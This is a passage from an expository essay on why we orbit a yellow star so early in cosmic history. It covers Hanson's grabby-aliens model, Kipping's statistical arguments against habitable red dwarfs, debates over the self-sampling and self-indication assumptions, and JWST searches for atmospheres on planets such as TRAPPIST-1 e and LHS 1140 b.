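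The proposed explanation is that the calculation ignores how civilisations affect each other's chances of arising. Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation grabby if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the volume it controls and prevents others from arising there. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, no untouched planets remain where a new civilisation could evolve, even around stars with trillions of years left. Anyone who finds themselves in an apparently empty universe must therefore have arisen before that happened.

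The model has three parameters, and one fact fixes each.

| Parameter | Fact that fixes it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time | The number of hard steps in Earth's history | a power of about 6 (plausibly 3 to 12) |
| How often grabby civilisations arise | Our date | about one per million galaxies |
| How fast they expand | We see none in the sky | over half the speed of light |

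This use of our date treats it as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations originate, whether or not we ever become one. The estimate of their expansion speed rests on a selection effect. We would see a slowly expanding civilisation long before it reached us, and it would fill a large part of the sky. A civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so almost all observers it has not yet reached see nothing.

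On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of them originate between 15 and 21 billion years after the Big Bang. Our date is slightly early by comparison but unremarkable. Our date was an input to the model, so this is not a successful prediction. The model does offer a reason why a date that looks extremely early among all habitable planet-years could be ordinary among civilisations.

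### What a deadline leaves unexplained

A deadline only partly resolves the red sky paradox. If it falls 20 billion years after the Big Bang, a planet that formed at the same time as Earth has at most about 11 billion years to produce observers, even if its star will shine for trillions. This removes the factor of 21ⁿ, but red dwarfs still outnumber yellow stars, so the odds are about 5 to 1 against a yellow star, as in Kipping's fast limit.

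Five to 1 is the best case, because some Sun-like stars die before the deadline, and when observers require hard steps, a shorter lifetime greatly reduces the chance that they appear. If all stars had formed at the beginning and observers needed six hard steps, a deadline at 20 billion years would leave the odds against a yellow star between 9 and 10 to 1. (This calculation uses Kipping's star counts and the lifetimes in Loeb and colleagues.) Those odds are far better than 46,000 to 1, but a deadline alone doesn't make a yellow star the likely place for observers.

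Hanson responded to this remainder in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a 2024 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees it is "modestly surprising" that we orbit a star as large as the Sun, but adds that small stars' share of potential planetary metabolism is smaller than their share of all stars. He presumably means that evolution goes faster where more living matter is active.

Hanson gives no figures, and the point is not obviously right. A planet in the habitable zone of a red dwarf receives roughly as much starlight as Earth does, so life there would need some other disadvantage, such as light less useful for photosynthesis. But even a slight disadvantage could be enough if there are hard steps, because it applies to each of them. If each of six steps took 1.3 times as long on red dwarf planets, their chance of producing observers would fall by a factor of five, which would cancel the difference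 in numbers. Hanson does not make this argument, but it follows from the formula for hard steps.

### Kipping's objections and Hanson's replies

Hanson wrote his post in reply to a video in which Kipping criticized the grabby-aliens model on three points. The first was that we don't know whether the hard-steps model is true. Kipping suggested that Earth's environment changes on a timescale linked to the Sun's lifetime, that life adapts to those changes, and that intelligence may be inevitable given a few billion years. Hanson replied that hard steps explain why intelligence took about half of the Sun's history to appear, whereas under Kipping's suggestion that timing would be a coincidence.

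This reply is weaker now that Mills and colleagues have described in detail how a changing environment could have delayed us. They still have to explain why the delay used up most of Earth's habitable time but not all of it. Kipping also objected that Hanson's model gives every planet the same number of hard steps. Hanson answered that if there are many possible paths to intelligence, one number of steps is probably far more likely than the others.

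A deadline could exist even if Hanson is wrong that evolution requires hard steps. Kipping's later paper, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), models the spread of self-replicating probes, or anything similar that makes a region unable to produce observers. It assumes that this spread is equally likely to start at any time after a chosen date. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one origin per million galaxies would be enough to fill half of the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. Without hard steps or very long-lived planets, however, there is less for a deadline to explain.

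Kipping's second criticism was that there is a simpler explanation for both our star and our date, which is that red dwarfs are not habitable for creatures like us. Hanson agrees that planets of small stars face more obstacles, but is more optimistic about those covered by deep oceans. His 2021 paper argues that flares, the loss of an atmosphere and one side permanently facing the star matter little on ocean worlds, which are common. Ruling out red dwarfs requires assuming that advanced life can arise only by a path much like Earth's. If their planets were only somewhat less habitable, that would not explain our date, because with hard steps the longest-lived planets produce most advanced life unless almost all of them are barren.

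Ocean worlds, however, weaken Hanson's explanation of why we orbit a yellow star. If more of those around red dwarfs can produce observers, there is more reason to propose a deadline, but the 5 to 1 ratio that remains even with a deadline becomes harder to explain. Kipping's answer removes both problems if the planets are barren. It also has some statistical support, since Kipping later found that a shorter habitable window cannot explain our position well unless the lightest stars are also excluded.

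The third criticism was that no experiment could refute very fast expansion, which made it a "Get Out of Jail Free card". Loeb, who criticised the model in the same month, argued that such speeds require unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson replied that he had inferred the speed from data, not assumed it. If we ever see these civilisations, we could confirm a high speed as easily as a low one, and we will learn sooner from engineering how fast travel can be.

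These replies support the claim that grabby civilisations expand fast better than the claim that they exist. If they exist, an empty sky is evidence that they expand fast, but we would also see an empty sky if there were none. One variant of the model makes an observable prediction. If the volumes that aliens control look only subtly different from the rest of space, expansion could be slower, and astronomers might find large circular borders in the sky.

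Hanson objected mainly to what Kipping's alternative implies about the expansion of civilisations. If intelligence is nearly inevitable on planets like Earth, and such planets are not extremely rare, the observable universe, with its roughly 10²⁴ stars, should contain an enormous number of civilisations. We see none, so the chance that any one of them expands visibly must be minute, which Hanson called "very bad news about our future". One reader commented that it need not be, because civilisations might prefer to stay compact, for example to avoid delays in communication. But this would have to be true of practically all of them. Hanson found it easier to believe that planets like Earth are very rare, or that early life almost always gets stuck in a form that cannot develop further.

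Similarly, in Hanson's own model, we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming grabby is below about 1 in 10,000. Hanson can accept that there were no others in the galaxy, whereas Kipping's view makes it hard to avoid concluding that there were some.

### Why we are not grabby aliens ourselves

In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (2023), the philosopher Walter Barta objects that the deadline replaces one surprise with another. He assumes that we should reason as if we were randomly selected from all observers, which is the self-sampling assumption with every observer in the reference class. Grabby aliens take over planets and so prevent most of the observers who would otherwise have arisen around red dwarfs. But if the aliens fill the universe for trillions of years, they should vastly outnumber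 everyone who evolved before the deadline. It is then surprising that we are not grabby aliens, and we are still as early among all observers as we were before.

Barta considers several ways to avoid this problem. One could reject the self-sampling assumption, but then our early date may not have needed explaining in the first place. One could restrict the reference class to observers who live on the planet where they evolved. Barta finds this arbitrary, since a similar restriction could exclude observers around red dwarfs. Or grabby aliens might not be observers in the relevant sense, perhaps because the expansion consists of unconscious machines, each civilisation merges into a single mind, or the expansion destroys everything in its path. Barta thinks each of these possibilities needs its own justification.

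The objection is strong if we are sampling from individuals, because members of a spacefaring civilisation would presumably belong to the reference class that Haqq-Misra and colleagues use. But Hanson and colleagues sample from the origins of civilisations, and each grabby civilisation has only one origin, however many descendants it has. If we count origins, as Kipping's formula also does, the deadline does make our date ordinary. But counting origins is hard to justify when each of us is an individual. In his 2026 model, Kipping avoids this problem by stipulating that regions taken over no longer contribute observers to our reference class, an assumption that Barta says needs defending.

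## Whether red dwarf planets produce observers

If red dwarf planets never produce observers, it is much less surprising that we orbit a yellow star and that we exist so early in the universe's history. Kipping infers from these two facts that such planets probably don't produce observers. Astronomers are also looking for direct evidence, mainly by testing whether the planets have atmospheres, but they have no clear answer yet.

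### Kipping's argument from our star and our date

Kipping's *Solar Hegemony*, released in 2025 and published in the *Astronomical Journal* in 2026, tries to explain why we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang and why our star has the mass it does. Its model has two unknowns. The mass threshold, M_crit, is the stellar mass below which no observers arise. The habitable window, T_win, is the longest time for which any planet can produce observers, however long its star lasts.

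Kipping simulated a million stars to find where and when observers should exist for different values of the two unknowns, the threshold and the window. He then compared how probable several hypotheses make our position. He averaged each probability over all the thresholds and windows that the hypothesis's prior allows, so values that fit badly count against the hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Limit at 2σ (about 95% confidence) | Probability of our position, compared with a threshold alone |
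|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with a fixed window of 10 billion years | threshold above 0.34 solar masses | 1.3 times higher |
| Threshold and window, both unknown | threshold above 0.45 | the same |
| Threshold alone | threshold above 0.59 | (baseline) |
| Short window alone | window under 210 billion years | 33 times lower |
| Cut-off date for the whole universe | date before 310 billion years | 69 times lower |
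| Chance | none | 1,600 times lower |

(The preprint's table appears to swap the window entries for the second and third hypotheses, which does not affect the thresholds given here.)

Kipping prefers a window of 10 billion years because geophysicists expect a planet like Earth to stay geologically active for roughly that long. This window also gives the most cautious limit on the threshold. A threshold of 0.34 solar masses excludes about two-thirds of all stars. The remaining red dwarfs are about as numerous as Sun-like stars, so with equal windows an observer would have an even chance of orbiting either. At 68% confidence (1σ), the threshold rises to 0.74 solar masses, which also excludes many K dwarfs.

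The averages from Kipping's 2021 formula show why a threshold does better than a window. If observers arise slowly, they are equally likely to appear in any year on any habitable planet. A hypothesis that allows observers in fewer of these years makes each remaining year, including ours, more probable.

| What the hypothesis allows | Habitable time per Sun-like star, in billions of years | Gain over chance |
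|---|---|---|
| All stars, for their whole lives | 3,266 | none |
| All stars, for at most 10 billion years | about 60 | about 55 times |
| Sun-like stars only, for their whole lives | 31 | 105 times |
| Sun-like stars only, for at most 10 billion years | about 9 | about 360 times |
| Only stars at least as heavy as the Sun | about 2 | over 1,000 times |

These gains differ from Kipping's Bayes factors, which use a more detailed population and average over many values. But they show that a short window or a cut-off date, such as Hanson's deadline, explains less because it leaves red dwarfs more numerous. Kipping overstates this in writing that a window has "no ability" to explain our star, since a window of 10 billion years would still raise our chance of orbiting a yellow star to 1 in 6.

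The table also shows why the 1σ limit is so high. The fit keeps improving as the threshold approaches the Sun's mass, and observers around any other star would find the same for their own star's mass. For a star of 0.3 solar masses, a threshold just below 0.3 would fit best. With only one observation, the 2σ limit seems a safer guide than the 1σ limit.

The factor of 1,600 that Kipping finds against chance applies only to chance combined with slow emergence, because the model has no emergence rate. If observers usually arise fast, the time at which we appeared is unremarkable, and the chance explanation requires only the 1-in-6 coincidence of his fast limit.

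David Waltham argued in 2017 that stars below about 0.65 solar masses must be less suitable for life, since Earth would otherwise be a very atypical inhabited planet. In *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), Sandora calculated that if a planet's chance of producing observers is proportional to its star's lifetime, an observer has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of orbiting a star at least as heavy as the Sun. Excluding stars below 0.35 solar masses, which mix completely and tend to flare, raises the chance only to 3%, while excluding those below 0.85 solar masses raises it to 57%. Sandora therefore favoured two explanations for a cutoff that high: planets with one side always facing their star are uninhabitable, or photosynthesis needs yellow light.

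### Whether our own existence is evidence

All these arguments use the self-sampling assumption. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist, and this cancels the argument against red dwarfs.

Let N_G be the number of observers around Sun-like stars and N_M the number around red dwarfs. Under self-sampling, the probability of orbiting a Sun-like star is N_G/(N_G + N_M), so the fact that we orbit one favours a small N_M. Self-indication multiplies this probability by the total number of observers, N_G + N_M, which leaves N_G, so the result no longer depends on N_M. In the slow limit, for example, habitable red dwarfs make our star 105 times less probable but also make observers 105 times more numerous. Our star would still be unusual, but it would give us no reason to think that red dwarfs are barren.

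Kipping discusses this objection without naming self-indication. He accepts that someone might have a strong prior in favor of a universe full of inhabited stars, and that this prior could outweigh his Bayes factor. He replies that such a prior is dogmatic, and that the Bayes factor still measures how much our position should change one's beliefs. The Bayes factor does measure this, but a large change from a lopsided prior can end at even odds. Self-indication also applies to every hypothesis about how many observers exist, so someone who accepts it isn't being dogmatic about red dwarfs in particular.

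The better reply is that self-indication supports strong conclusions on too little evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, by Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, gives an example using a related method that has the same effect. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a cell and has no idea how common life is, so she gives every order of magnitude equal weight. From her existence alone, she would conclude with 99.9% confidence that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Philosophers call this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher.

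Their own method conditions on an observer with exactly Alice's memories existing and on her being selected from all observers. If each observer around a Sun-like star has a tiny chance ε of being Alice, she exists with probability εN_G. If she exists, her chance of being selected is 1/(N_G + N_M). Multiplying these probabilities gives N_G/(N_G + N_M) again, multiplied by the constant ε. This supports Kipping's reasoning, with N_G and N_M counting individuals rather than civilisations.

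A single observation can establish little without a specific alternative hypothesis. Brewer and colleagues consider someone born in Wales who knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. If she considers every division of people between the two equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. By the same arithmetic, someone with no prior view about how observers are divided between red dwarfs and Sun-like stars should become only 75% confident that most orbit Sun-like stars. Kipping's factor is much larger because he compares his threshold with a hypothesis on which red dwarfs have nearly all the observers.

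The formula also shows why we cannot infer from our date alone when any red dwarf observers live. If we include the date, the probability becomes N_G f_G/(N_G + N_M), where f_G is the density of Sun-like stars' observers at our date. The formula does not include the corresponding density for red dwarfs, so the total number of red dwarf observers counts against the hypothesis whenever they live.

### How many temperate planets there are

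Planet counts can partly test Kipping's resolution IV, which requires habitable planets to be 104 times rarer around red dwarfs than around Sun-like stars if observers arise slowly, and five times rarer if they arise fast. NASA conservatively estimates that about half of Sun-like stars have a rocky planet that could hold liquid water. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite 20% for red dwarfs, which would make such planets 2.5 times rarer there. That difference would raise our chance of orbiting a Sun-like star to 1 in 3 if observers arise fast, but only to about 2% if they arise slowly. The factor of 2.5 is also uncertain because the two estimates use different definitions.

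The smallest red dwarfs, which Kipping wanted surveys to cover, seem to have different types of planets from larger stars. A 2026 study using data from NASA's TESS satellite found few sub-Neptunes (planets somewhat smaller than Neptune, usually with thick gas) around these stars, according to McMaster University's *new findings about exoplanets challenge theories of planet formation*. The researchers think planet formation there may favour water-rich worlds. Croswell reported in *Science News* that a search of about 200 low-mass red dwarfs found no planets like Jupiter, probably because the discs around young red dwarfs contain too little solid material. Neither result implies a shortage of rocky planets. Water-rich worlds could resist drying out, but observers might find it hard to develop fire and metalworking on a planet without land.

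### Looking for air

A planet with the right size and temperature can still lack an atmosphere, and without one, liquid water can't last on its surface. Small red dwarfs are the best places to look for atmospheres, because a planet blocks or emits a larger share of the total light when its star is small and dim. The James Webb Space Telescope has concentrated on TRAPPIST-1, which has about 9% of the Sun's mass.

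One way to check for a thick atmosphere is to compare a planet's day and night sides, since the atmosphere would carry heat between them. Gillon, Ducrot and colleagues (2025), in *First JWST thermal phase curves of temperate terrestrial exoplanets*, observed TRAPPIST-1's two innermost planets for 59 hours. The day side of TRAPPIST-1 b was about 490 kelvin (217 °C), and its night side gave off no detectable heat. The day side of TRAPPIST-1 c was about 369 kelvin (96 °C). The measurements are strong evidence against either planet having an atmosphere as thick as Earth's with an effective greenhouse effect. Planet b is probably bare rock, while c may have a thin oxygen atmosphere.

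These two planets receive about four times and twice as much light as Earth, respectively, so they were never good candidates for observers. They show that planets close to a very small star can lose their air or never have much, but they don't show that this happens to planets farther out.

TRAPPIST-1 e is a better test. It orbits in the habitable zone and has 0.92 times Earth's radius and 0.69 times its mass. Glidden, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *JWST-TST DREAMS*, analysed starlight that passed the planet's edge during four transits (passages in front of the star). Any gases there would leave a pattern in the light's spectrum. The team found no strong evidence for or against an atmosphere. The data exclude some hydrogen-rich atmospheres and weakly disfavour ones rich in carbon dioxide, but both bare rock and a nitrogen-rich atmosphere fit adequately.

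The main obstacle is the star, whose spots and bright patches add their own patterns to the data. Espinoza and colleagues, who published the observations in a companion paper also called *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025), could not reproduce these patterns with existing stellar models. Astronomers are now observing consecutive transits of planets e and b so that they can use b, which probably has no atmosphere, to measure the star's contribution. Crane's *Atmosfera di casa* (June 2026) still described an atmosphere on e as unconfirmed. *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* (2026) addresses the same problem for planet c, which could still be bare rock or have a thin atmosphere.

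For a few weeks in 2026, the planet LHS 1140 b seemed to have settled whether a rocky planet in a red dwarf's habitable zone can keep an atmosphere. It has 5.6 times Earth's mass and orbits an old, quiet red dwarf. *Strict Limits on Helium Absorption from LHS 1140 b* (2026) places it well on the favourable side of the "cosmic shoreline", a proposed dividing line between planets with enough gravity to hold an atmosphere against their star's radiation and those without. In July, *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet* (2026) reported signs of helium leaving the planet, and Gohd (2026) covered the result in *Astronomers discover 1st atmosphere around a rocky Earth-like planet*.

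The helium signal from LHS 1140 b was an extra 1.24% of absorption, with an uncertainty of 0.23%, according to *No Persistent Helium Absorption in LHS 1140 b* (2026). It did not reappear in a second transit in 2025, and in August 2026 three analyses of four Webb transits found no helium either. *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits* (2026) concludes that the original detection "may be spurious", although helium could still escape in bursts that appear in no more than about half of transits. The planet may still have another kind of atmosphere. Even confirmed helium would have shown only that the planet holds gas, because a helium-rich planet may not have a surface where anything could live.

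*Atmospheric Retrieval of Combined JWST, HST, and Ground-Based Observations* (Cowing, 2026) reports a featureless spectrum for GJ 1132 b, a hotter rocky planet. A flat spectrum fits bare rock, but high clouds can also produce one.

If all temperate planets of Sun-like stars keep their air, air loss alone can resolve the paradox in the slow limit only if at most one temperate red dwarf planet in 104 keeps its own. To support that with 95% confidence, astronomers would need to find about 310 airless planets in a row. The Royal Astronomical Society's *The best places to look for alien life* (2026) puts the number of known rocky planets most likely to be habitable at just under 50, around stars of all kinds. In the fast limit, where one in five could keep its air, 14 airless planets in a row would be enough. One clear detection of an atmosphere on TRAPPIST-1 e would be more informative, because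 finding one so early would be very unlikely if only one planet in 104 kept its air.

### The bright youth of red dwarfs

Kipping thinks the least contrived explanation of his threshold is that red dwarfs prevent any life on their planets. If simple life survived there for trillions of years, it is hard to see why observers would never evolve from it.

Early water loss is the best candidate for a barrier that keeps observers from arising on red dwarf planets. Red dwarfs can take up to a billion years to settle on the main sequence, and they are much brighter during that time. A planet that now receives as much light as Earth could have spent hundreds of millions of years as a runaway greenhouse. Ultraviolet light would split its water vapour, and the hydrogen would escape to space. The planet could lose several times as much water as Earth's oceans hold.

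Glidden and colleagues give reasons why the TRAPPIST-1 planets might or might not have kept their atmospheres. The star's X-rays and ultraviolet light may have been enough to strip away all of the planets' atmospheres. But carbon dioxide can cool the upper atmosphere and slow the loss, and volcanoes or comets can replace what escapes. A magnetic field would not necessarily help, and might even increase the escape. Some models of planet formation also give the planets a large initial supply of water. Earth's oceans are about 0.02% of its mass, so an Earth-mass planet that began as 1% water would have more than 40 oceans' worth and could lose several and still have oceans.

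The bright phase matters to the paradox only if its damage is permanent. If the planet never regains its water, it was never habitable in Kipping's sense, which supports resolution IV. If water and air return after the bright phase, the planet has lost only one billion years of an average lifetime of 651 billion.

### Flares, permanent day and red light

Repeated flares can damage a planet's ozone layer and help to erode its atmosphere. In 59 hours of observations, Gillon and colleagues recorded four small flares from TRAPPIST-1 and a larger disturbance that looked like a double flare. A few metres of water block most harmful ultraviolet light, though, and flares might help life to begin by supplying ultraviolet light that quiet red dwarfs lack. Red dwarfs also become less active with age. Unless flares remove the air, they seem more likely to restrict or postpone life on land than to prevent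 observers from appearing for trillions of years.

Planets in a red dwarf's habitable zone orbit so closely that tides usually keep one side facing the star. The night side could become cold enough for a thin atmosphere to freeze onto the ground. In climate models that Gillon and colleagues ran for TRAPPIST-1 b, carbon dioxide in one very thin atmosphere froze onto the night side. A thicker atmosphere can carry enough heat there to prevent this. Permanent daylight can also produce thick clouds beneath the star, which reflect its light and cool the planet. This is one reason the climate limits used by Haqq-Misra and colleagues let a red dwarf planet receive more starlight than a planet of a G dwarf. These models show that temperate conditions are possible, but they do not test whether a world without days and seasons slows the evolution of intelligence.

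The colour of the light is a more direct reason for slow evolution, as in Kipping's resolution II. If stars radiate as black bodies, about 37% of the Sun's energy falls between 400 and 700 nanometres, the range that most plants use. The share is about 4% for TRAPPIST-1 and about 17% for a star of half the Sun's mass. A red dwarf planet that received as much total starlight as Earth would therefore have between a tenth and a half as much light for plants like ours.

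How much this matters depends on which wavelengths photosynthesis can use. Sandora gets a threshold of 0.85 solar masses by assuming a narrow range of 600 to 750 nanometres, and considers 400 to 1,100 nanometres as an optimistic alternative. Some bacteria on Earth use infrared light beyond 1,000 nanometres, though without producing oxygen. Light may also not be what limits growth, since nutrient shortages often do so on Earth.

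A pessimistic assumption is that dim light makes every hard step take ten times as long on all red dwarf planets. If three steps remain hard throughout, the odds would still favour a red dwarf by about 46 to 1, down from 46,000 to 1. The delay could explain why few observers have appeared around red dwarfs so far, but most red dwarf observers would then live in the far future, and our early date would still need an explanation.
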